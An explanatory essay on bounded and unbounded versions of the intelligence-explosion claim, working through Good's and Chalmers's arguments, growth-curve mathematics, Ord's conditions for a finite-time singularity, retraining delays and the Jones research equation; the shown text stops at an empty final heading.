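# Bounded and unbounded versions of the intelligence-explosion claim

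## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the growth curves behind it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones, so that capability grows far faster than human researchers alone could manage. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea to a wide readership in 1965, and philosophers, economists and AI companies now use the term for a range of claims. These run from modest claims that AI research would go several times faster for a while and then meet a limit, to extreme claims that progress would accelerate forever or even reach infinity on a particular date. All of them rest on the same loop, but the outcome depends on quantities that Good's argument did not include.

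### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea to a 1959 text in which Good described using a good enough machine to design a better one.

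The argument's first step is stronger than it may look. If people build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can build something better than the best that people can build, and so better than itself. Repeating the step is harder to justify, because the argument doesn't establish how large the next improvement will be or how long it will take. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object for this reason to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In their models, machines can take over all AI research without causing an explosion, either because new ideas become harder to find or because the process runs short of something other than intelligence.

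### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

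1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to continue. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could hold even if intelligence rose too slowly to be called an explosion.

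Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The extension premise depends on whether the method that first produces AI can be improved. A program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution can be, but making a brain emulation more accurate would not make it more capable than the original brain. Chalmers thought emulated brains would still speed up the search for a method that people could extend.

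The argument for an explosion depends on the amplification premise. Chalmers imagined a sequence of systems, each created by the one before and more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount. For the sequence to continue, an increase in intelligence must always bring a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called this assumption the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial in the argument.

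If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its parent, intelligence passes 100 times its starting value in the 49th generation. Chalmers offered that multiple as a possible mark of superintelligence. In his example of how such growth could fail, a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every generation still improves on its parent, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

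Chalmers had two replies to this worry. The first is that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system over a limited number of generations, perhaps fewer than a hundred. This makes the assumption much easier to accept. The second is that small differences in design ability among people seem to have large effects. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of the kind. This is weak evidence, because it compares two people facing the same open problem, whereas the thesis is about successive designers, each of whom starts after the previous one has made the easier improvements.

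Chalmers also conceded that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If intelligence rises by a constant ratio on one measure, it rises by a constant amount on the logarithm of that measure, and the explosion seems to vanish. He therefore accepted only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. A second version of his argument replaces intelligence with a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and requires that capacity to correlate with the ones people care about. If the correlation is weak, an explosion in programming ability might bring little progress on social problems. Chalmers considered the strength of such correlations an open question, but he thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to build the successor.

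Chalmers's sequence doesn't specify how long each generation takes, so 49 generations could take 49 weeks or several centuries. He discussed the pace separately as a "speed explosion", in which each generation of machines also works faster than the last. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepted that physical law rules out the infinite version, so he concluded only that both speed and intelligence might rise far beyond the human level in a relatively short time.

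### The premises of a quantitative version

A theory of how fast and how far progress will go must first specify what is growing. The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* identifies three components of any such hypothesis: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. It uses the general intelligence of artificial agents as the quantity. Recent economic models mostly use something easier to measure, algorithmic efficiency (A), which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on this measure.

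Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a model of computational efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He suggests treating the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent as well as more efficient.

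With a quantity in hand, the claim needs six premises:

1. AI systems can do the research, including the parts that now depend on human judgement about which ideas to pursue.
2. Each gain makes further gains easy enough to find. This is the proportionality thesis in economic form, and diminishing returns are the main threat to it.
3. No scarce input blocks the loop. Researchers need computing power for their experiments and data for training, and a larger supply of clever AI labour does not create either directly.
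4. Cycles can keep shortening. The generation time is the time one full cycle of improvement takes, from one AI system to the successor it helps build, and it includes training runs and experiments as well as thought.
5. Any ceiling is far off, where a ceiling is a level of capability or efficiency that progress approaches but cannot pass.
6. The gains spread beyond AI research, into science, industry and the rest of the economy.

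Good's argument gives a reason for the first premise, assumes the next four, and barely addresses the sixth. Chalmers's requirement of a correlation between capacities is an early form of the sixth premise.

### Growth curves

The versions of the claim differ in the shape of their growth curves. In the table below, dA/dt is the rate at which A changes, k is a constant that sets the pace, and K is a ceiling.

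| Curve | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = k | A gains the same amount every year |
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | A gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays constant |
| Super-exponential | dA/dt = f(A), where f(A)/A eventually exceeds every fixed level | The percentage rate itself keeps rising, and A eventually overtakes every exponential |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA^p, with p above 1 | The percentage rate rises so steeply that A reaches infinity at a finite date |
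| Logistic | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | A looks exponential at first, then flattens out as it nears the ceiling K |

Economists describe the strength of the links in such models by elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output Y caused by a 1 per cent change in one input X, with other inputs held fixed: ε = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y). If Y = X^a, the elasticity is simply a. The growth exponent p in dA/dt = kA^p is therefore itself an elasticity: when A is 1 per cent higher, it improves about p per cent faster. (Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that other papers use for the returns to research effort.)

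The threshold is p = 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and increases if p is above 1. To see how sharply the paths diverge, suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 a year, so that A at first doubles roughly once a year whatever the exponent.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
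|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 33 | 411 |
| 7 | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |

For p = 1.2, the solution is A = (1 − 0.14t)^(−5). A goes to infinity as t approaches about 7.1 years, because the term in parentheses falls to zero.

After one year the slowest and fastest curves differ by only about 10 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in the real data. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected for the annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency, across the whole process of building a model, include both 3.5-fold and 10-fold. It is therefore very hard to estimate p from a short record of progress, even though growth a few years later depends almost entirely on it. In the column for p = 0.8, growth is slower than exponential, but A still rises 30-fold in seven years, so a loop that falls short of the threshold can bring a great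 deal of progress.

Infinity in these models is a sign that the equation has stopped applying. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real quantity of this kind would become infinite. Proponents claim that a hyperbola may describe part of the growth path better than an exponential does, just as an exponential describes the early part of a logistic curve.

### Two measures of AI capability

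Algorithmic efficiency is defined relative to a level of capability, so measuring it requires a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A regression that Cunningham and colleagues ran on Epoch's data implies that a tenfold increase in training computation goes with a rise of about 15 points. The ECI has no natural zero or unit of intelligence, so a straight line on it could equally well be an exponential on another scale.

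The research organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures: an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test, and a system could reach it and still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning.

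### Four versions of the claim

A one-off speed-up multiplies the rate of progress by a fixed factor but leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged. In the example above, with p equal to 1, AI assistance might triple k from 0.7 to 2.1. The doubling time would drop from about twelve months to four and stay there. The change could be dramatic for people living through it, but it would not cause further speed-ups.

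In bounded acceleration, the growth rate rises for a time, then levels off or falls because a limit binds. Ord considers one such path quite plausible, in which growth starts out exponential at human speed, becomes super-exponential while automation shortens the generation time, returns to exponential at a much faster rate once that time can get no shorter, and finally slows along a logistic curve as it nears a ceiling.

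In super-exponential growth without a singularity, the percentage growth rate rises without bound, but A remains finite on every date. An example is dA/dt = kA log A, with A starting above 1. Singular growth, of which hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind, reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. Economists had already made this distinction for output. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham's (2026) survey of the vocabulary since Good, credits Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones with separating "Type I" explosions, in which growth rates increase without bound but stay finite, from "Type II" explosions, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Which type occurs depends on how fast the growth rate rises and, in a loop with distinct cycles, on whether the generation time shrinks towards zero.

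The four versions depend on the six premises to very different degrees. A one-off speed-up requires little more than AI doing a large share of the research. Bounded acceleration requires adequate returns and inputs for a period, and a ceiling far enough away to leave room for it. Super-exponential growth without a singularity requires returns and inputs to hold up indefinitely and no ceiling. Singular growth requires all of this and also that the cycles keep getting shorter. As claims about AI progress, none of the four requires the gains to spread to the wider economy, so evidence of fast AI research is not yet evidence of fast economic growth.

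### Competing uses of "recursive self-improvement"

People on all sides use one phrase, recursive self-improvement (RSI), for all these possibilities. Ord deliberately applies it to everything from research that humans still mostly do to research that AI does alone, and to outcomes ranging from a faster pace by some multiple, through gains that quickly fizzle out, to an explosion. Other writers restrict the term in different ways. According to a note for METR by two of Cunningham's team, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from AI to its own improvement, Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous improvement. Cunningham's survey also quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version of RSI, in which an AI system designs its own successor,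 from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories see a compounding rise in productivity. At the extreme end, the survey quotes Tom Davidson and colleagues, who say RSI creates a loop that leads to an intelligence explosion, and whose model includes a case that goes to infinity in finite time.

Cunningham and colleagues responded by giving up RSI as a technical term. Their table of definitions puts four others in its place:

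| Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow |
| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computation |
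| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

These terms do not match the four growth versions one for one. A feedback loop may produce only a one-off speed-up. Full automatability means that machines can do all the work, which leaves the shape of the growth curve open. Self-sustaining acceleration is compatible with either an early limit or endless growth, and the paper predicts that it could come in temporary "growth spurts". Only the paper's definition of an intelligence explosion matches a single version, singular growth. That definition is far stricter than Good's, since he wrote of machines leaving human intelligence far behind and his argument does not require infinite growth. Two writers can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible while expecting the same course of events.

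The definition of self-sustaining acceleration also requires that an upward bend in the ECI would have appeared even if the numbers of chips and researchers had stayed fixed. A growth curve alone cannot show this. AI progress may speed up because companies are buying more chips and hiring more researchers every year, in which case the acceleration depends on that spending.

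## When growth faster than exponential reaches a singularity

In the power-law formula dA/dt = kA^p, algorithmic efficiency (A) reaches infinity at a finite date whenever its growth is faster than exponential. Ord argues that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Other equations produce growth that overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. When a model also includes the time each cycle of improvement takes, strong feedback normally produces this milder growth.

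### The blow-up condition

Ord replaces the power law with the general equation dA/dt = f(A). The function f has to stay positive, so that A never stalls on the way up. Whether A reaches infinity depends on how long the climb takes. While A is growing at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes a driver its length divided by the speed. Adding up these times over the whole climb, from the starting value A₀ to infinity, gives the date of the singularity:

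t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A = A₀ to A = ∞

A reaches infinity at time t* if this integral is finite, and never does otherwise. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition. For dA/dt = kA^p, starting at A = 1, the integral equals 1/(k(p − 1)) when p is above 1 and is infinite otherwise. With k = 0.7 a year and p = 1.2, as in the earlier example, the singularity comes after 7.1 years.

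The condition explains why A log A, the earlier example of super-exponential growth without a singularity, never reaches infinity in finite time. The percentage growth rate is log A (the natural logarithm), which rises without limit as A rises. The time A takes to grow is the integral of dA/(A log A). Substituting u = log A turns this into the integral of du/u, which is log u, or log(log A). This grows extremely slowly but without limit, so A would need infinite time to reach infinity. Solving the equation gives A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

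The table below compares four functions, each starting from A = e (about 2.72). The entries give the number of time units A takes to reach each level.

| Level of A | f = A | f = A log A | f = A(log A)² | f = A² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 10^100 | 229 | 5.4 | 0.996 | 0.37 |
| 10^10,000 | 23,025 | 10.0 | 0.99996 | 0.37 |
| Infinity | never | never | 1 | 0.37 |

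If efficiency A grows at a rate of A log A, it rises from a million to 10^100 in less than three units of time but stays finite at every date. Multiplying that rate by another factor of log A restores the singularity, which occurs after exactly one unit of time.

Ord describes a family of functions in this zone. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, a further nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential, and so on, all without a singularity. Raising the last factor in any of these functions to a power above 1 produces a singularity. The zone is very narrow, and the power law has no cases in it, because A^p with p above 1 eventually outgrows every function in the family.

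Ord offers a reason why real progress might fall into this zone. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, perhaps because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. But he concedes that duplicated work, or ideas that become harder to find, could easily push growth out of the zone. He writes that if the argument ended here, the possibility would be little more than a footnote.

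The blow-up condition also resolves part of a difficulty raised by Chalmers, that an explosion on one measure of intelligence can vanish on the logarithm of that measure. If A goes to infinity on some date, log A goes to infinity on the same date. But a singularity on one measure carries over to another only if both rise without limit together. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems with checkable solutions, so algorithmic efficiency could become infinite while AI systems remained weak in fields where nobody has a clear way to grade answers. A broader measure of intelligence would then remain finite.

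### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Computer scientists worked on this mathematics long before the recent economic models. Good's 1965 paper contained no explicit model of growth to infinity, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out, and an early simple one came twenty years later. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists to which people keep adding machines. In his model, c is the size of the community compared with its size at the start, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers:

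dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

The equation for c means that money buys more researchers when computing is cheaper. The equation for x means that computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that the original community would double x every four years. A community twice as large, half human and half machine, would double x every two years.

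Combining the equations gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. The squared term dominates for large c, and c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R, so spending affects only the date. At R = 1, a year's spending at the initial prices would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has, and Solomonoff put the singularity 4.62 years away. The wait was 11.11 years at a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years at a hundredth, which is less than five times as long as at R = 1.

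Solomonoff didn't expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have broken down, and he identified the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. Earlier falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that successors nobody had yet discovered would follow. He made a bounded forecast that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years.

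In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) tried to find out how optimistic a model's assumptions must be to produce a singularity. He let computers add to the world's stock of knowledge W at a rate equal to their speed V, and assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. This model reaches a singularity, but he called the second assumption "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. Weakening it changed the result less than he expected. The model still reached a singularity when speed rose only as the square of knowledge, and growth became exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge.

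A later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003), narrowed down the threshold. An exponent of 1.01 delays the singularity until t = 100, but any exponent above 1 still produces one. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives double-exponential growth without a singularity, and squaring the factor in parentheses brings the singularity back. Moravec thus found by experiment the boundary that the blow-up condition describes in general.

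The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, but he doubted that growth would reach a mathematical one. In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, which Ord reports, Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A because it avoids the vertical asymptote. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He believed that long-run data already showed doubly exponential growth, a view Ord traces to *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The basic equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his later book, produce only ordinary exponential growth, because speed is proportional to knowledge and knowledge grows in proportion to speed, so the evidence for anything faster comes from his data.

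That evidence is weaker than it looks. An entry on the same law in Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004) describes the growth rate as itself growing exponentially, and gives three doubling times for the computing power that a fixed sum buys: three years at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950, and about one year by 2004. A double exponential fitted to the first two figures predicts about 1.3 years for 2004. A straight line through the same two figures predicts about 0.9 years and reaches zero around 2050, which implies hyperbolic growth with a singularity at that date. Three rounded numbers can't decide between the two curves, although only the hyperbola reaches infinity in finite time.

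### Why the length of a cycle matters

All of these equations are continuous, so a gain speeds up progress immediately. In practice, a better training method produces better AI researchers only after someone has used it to build a system. Ord therefore divides progress into cycles. If A_n is efficiency after n cycles, the next cycle raises it to A_n + f(A_n), and the nth cycle has generation time T_n.

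Suppose every cycle takes six months and adds f(A) = A² to efficiency A. Starting from 2, efficiency rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches 3,263,442 after two years. This growth is double exponential, but it has no singularity, because only a finite number of cycles finish by any given date and each adds a finite amount. By contrast, the continuous equation dA/dt = A², starting from the same value, reaches infinity after half a unit of time.

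The same reasoning applies if cycles become shorter but never fall below some minimum. With a minimum of one month, at most twelve cycles fit into a year, and twelve finite gains have a finite sum. A minimum cycle length therefore rules out a singularity no matter how productive the research becomes, but it doesn't rule out super-exponential growth, as the example with six-month cycles shows.

To reach infinity, A needs infinitely many cycles within a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The gains must also add up without bound. His theorem is that growth in cycles has a singularity if and only if both conditions hold:

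- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- The sum of the gains in A is infinite.

If the sum of the generation times is infinite, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. If the sum of the gains is finite, A has an upper limit. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before then.

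A singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum, not just to shrink towards zero. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the cycles eventually last only seconds, but their total length, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, at roughly 100 years. Ord points out that multiplying A by 2^A every cycle produces no singularity when cycles take 1/n years, while adding only 1/n to A in the nth cycle produces one when they take 1/n^1.01 years.

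The comparison also shows that we can infer little about the speed of growth from whether it is singular. In the version with gains of 1/n, A rises by only about 14 over the first million cycles. Conversely, AI that made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve would bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers fast enough to be dangerous.

Falling doubling times can mislead for a related reason. In the example with six-month cycles, the step from 42 to 1,806 contains 5.4 doublings and the step from 1,806 to 3,263,442 contains 10.8. The average doubling time therefore halves from about 1.1 months to under 0.6, and it will keep falling towards zero even though the generation time never changes. Such a fall is evidence of super-exponential growth, but only the generation time can show whether that growth reaches a singularity.

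Real research doesn't always come in separate generations, since developers can change one part of a system while another is still in training. Ord acknowledges this and shows that the result doesn't depend on separate generations. In a continuous equation where today's progress depends on the level of A a fixed time ago, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot reach a singularity.

### Solomonoff's example with a minimum cycle time

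Ord simplifies Solomonoff's model to a sequence of doublings in the speed of the computers that do the research. The timing is the same as in Chalmers's speed explosion, with infinitely many doublings in 48 months. The example satisfies the Zeno condition because nothing stops the cycles from shrinking. Ord notes that this is unrealistic because there are practical limits to how quickly manufacturers can produce a new generation of chips.

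If no cycle can take less than one month, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth takes a month instead of three weeks, and every later one also takes a month. After 46.5 months A has grown 32-fold, and from then on it grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 each year. On the date when the original model reaches infinity, A is 64 times its starting value.

The outcome depends heavily on the minimum, as the same calculation with longer ones shows:

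| Shortest possible cycle | Time until cycles stop shortening | A by then | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42 months | 8-fold | 4-fold a year |
| 3 months | 45 months | 16-fold | 16-fold a year |
| 1 month | 46.5 months | 32-fold | 4,096-fold a year |

For the first three and a half years, the three paths are identical to one another and to the path that ends in infinity, so an observer watching A during that time could not tell them apart. To predict what comes next, the observer would have to know why a cycle takes as long as it does.

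### Ord's four phases

In the bounded path that Ord considers plausible, growth is exponential at human speed, then accelerates, then becomes exponential at machine speed, and finally plateaus. This path depends mainly on a minimum generation time, which ends the acceleration. The growth rate climbs more slowly towards the end of the acceleration, as the remaining delays become harder to remove.

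Numbers from the example with a one-month minimum give a sense of the proportions. The acceleration lasts almost four years and raises A only 32-fold. If the ceiling is a billion times above the starting level, about 25 more doublings remain, and at machine speed these take about two years. Most of the gain therefore comes during the steady exponential that follows the acceleration. (The slowdown near the ceiling would stretch those two years somewhat.)

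Once the cycle time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential only if every cycle improves A by the same proportion. If each cycle adds the same absolute amount, growth becomes linear. If the proportion keeps rising, growth remains super-exponential. Ord finds a constant proportion quite plausible, but he assumes it, and diminishing returns to research could undermine the assumption well before the cycle time reaches its minimum.

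### How short a cycle could become

The cycles in AI development range in length from seconds to decades. Designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that organises the model's work and gives it tools, in seconds. Ord doubts that the fastest cycles can drive an explosion by themselves. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably find some improvements and then run out. He thinks every cycle probably has some minimum length, even if AI shortens it substantially.

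*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Tom Davidson wrote for the research group Forethought and described as a rough research note, puts the training time for a leading AI system at about three months and the gap between frontier model releases at one to two years. If research took no time and training still took three months, four generations would fit into a year. With a doubling in each generation, growth would be 16-fold a year, as in the table above, which is fast but far from an explosion.

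Davidson answers that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. His rough median estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can achieve this by using one extra doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay is proportionally greater in aggressive scenarios. If one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two. Davidson also assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips to halve its duration, and warns that retraining could slow progress much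 more if they can't.

His spreadsheet model gives longer delays. It starts when AI has just automated all AI research and software is improving about ten times faster than in 2025. The entries below give the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
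|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times longer in the spreadsheet, compared with 20 per cent longer in the simpler analysis. The results differ because developers in the simpler analysis can shorten training gradually as research speeds up, whereas the spreadsheet begins with long training runs and very fast research. The delay therefore depends on how suddenly automation arrives.

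Neither calculation tests whether a minimum generation time would prevent a singularity. In the spreadsheet, half of the computing power goes to research and half to continuously retraining the existing AI, so there is no gap between generations. In the simpler analysis, training times halve indefinitely. Both estimate the delay on the assumption that training can become arbitrarily fast. Davidson doesn't claim more than this, since he expects AI to reach some other limit before infinity.

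His median figures also imply that very short cycles would require enormous progress. Cutting a three-month training run to one day means halving it about six and a half times. If each halving comes with six doublings of software efficiency, the total is about 39 doublings, or a roughly 500-billion-fold improvement. Software efficiency might reach a ceiling well before that.

Davidson and Daniel Eth gave a broader set of replies in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Developers might improve existing systems through scaffolding, prompting and brief extra training, or modify parts of them without starting again. AI researchers might find an approach that needs much less training. Training length is also partly a commercial choice, and if a model soon became obsolete, its developer would have a strong reason to finish the next one sooner.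 In their example, algorithms become 30 times more efficient while training runs take two months. Developers could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system.

Eth and Davidson conclude that the need for training would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it, although they call this an open question. Their argument is reasonable if "delay" means that acceleration could continue for a while despite retraining. They also claim that "training runs could eventually approach zero duration" as long as each is somewhat faster than the last, but this doesn't follow without an extra assumption. If runs take 60 days, then 45, then 37.5, with each closing half of the remaining gap to 30 days, they keep getting faster but always take more than 30 days. Even runs that do approach zero may shrink too slowly to meet the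 Zeno condition. Ord, discussing their proposal, expects training time to stop falling at some finite limit, which would end the period of singular growth.

### What a singular model can predict

Singular equations can still be useful, since their proponents claim only that a hyperbola fits part of the growth path. Ord adds that this part may be brief but still cover a huge range of capability, because a hyperbola rises so steeply towards the end.

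The equation dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K) describes hyperbolic growth in efficiency, A, with a ceiling at K. If A starts at 1 and K is a million, then at A = 10,000 the growth rate is only 1 per cent below that of the pure hyperbolic model, dA/dt = A². The pure model is therefore accurate over a 10,000-fold improvement in efficiency, even though it wrongly predicts that efficiency will become infinite in finite time. Over that range it would be a much better guide than an exponential.

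This defence is sound, but it changes the claim. Someone who uses a hyperbola this way predicts rapid acceleration over some range and has to explain separately where that range ends. The singularity date is then only an upper limit on how long the model can remain valid.

Researchers can estimate how strongly progress responds to A only over the range they have observed, and an elasticity above 1 means that growth is accelerating in that range. But the blow-up condition depends on f(A) as A goes to infinity. If f(A) equals A² up to a million and a million times A afterwards, every measurement below a million gives an elasticity of 2, but A ends up growing exponentially. Returns can also be weak at first and explosive later. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of f.

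Even an elasticity that stays above 1 forever doesn't guarantee a singularity. Growth with f(A) = A log A never reaches one, although its elasticity, 1 + 1/log A, is above 1 at every finite level. Growth with f(A) = A^1.05 does reach one, and its elasticity is always 1.05. At A = 1,000,000, the elasticity of A log A is about 1.07, so a researcher who measured both processes at that level would find stronger returns in the one without a singularity. With real data, the measurement error would be far larger than the difference between them.

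Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He suggests also considering how the elasticity is changing, and how quickly and how far developers can cut the generation time. Outsiders know little about the generation time, so he suggests that governments might require frontier AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

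## Diminishing returns to research

Growth in algorithmic efficiency (A) accelerates only if the growth exponent p is above 1, and two opposing effects determine p. Better AI supplies more research labour, which speeds up progress, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, which slows it down. Economists have studied the same opposing effects in ordinary research since the 1990s, and several recent models of AI progress use their equation.

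### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's original use, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating.

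The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate of technology, A, is δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially forever. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate from the same researchers. For any β above 0, exponential growth needs an ever larger research workforce. As Ord explains, Jones thought that technology had met this need indirectly, by allowing the population to grow.

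The same expression gives the returns to research, r. Suppose the number of researchers, L, rises by 1 per cent and stays there. L^λ rises by about λ per cent, so growth speeds up. Growth returns to its old rate once A^β is also about λ per cent above its previous path, which happens when A is about λ/β per cent higher. Therefore r = λ/β.

### Replacing human researchers with AI

In Jones's equation, more technology does not directly create more researchers. AI changes this. If AI systems do all the research and A is their computational efficiency, the amount of research labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by A. Substituting L = CA gives

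dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held fixed, δC^λ is the constant k, and the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. Growth accelerates if extra labour speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

The literature uses the letter r for both quantities. Ord's r is the growth exponent p, but in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, r is λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and λ/β is 2. The two quantities pass 1 together, but at other values they differ unless β is 1, since p − 1 = β(λ/β − 1).

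### Two worked cases

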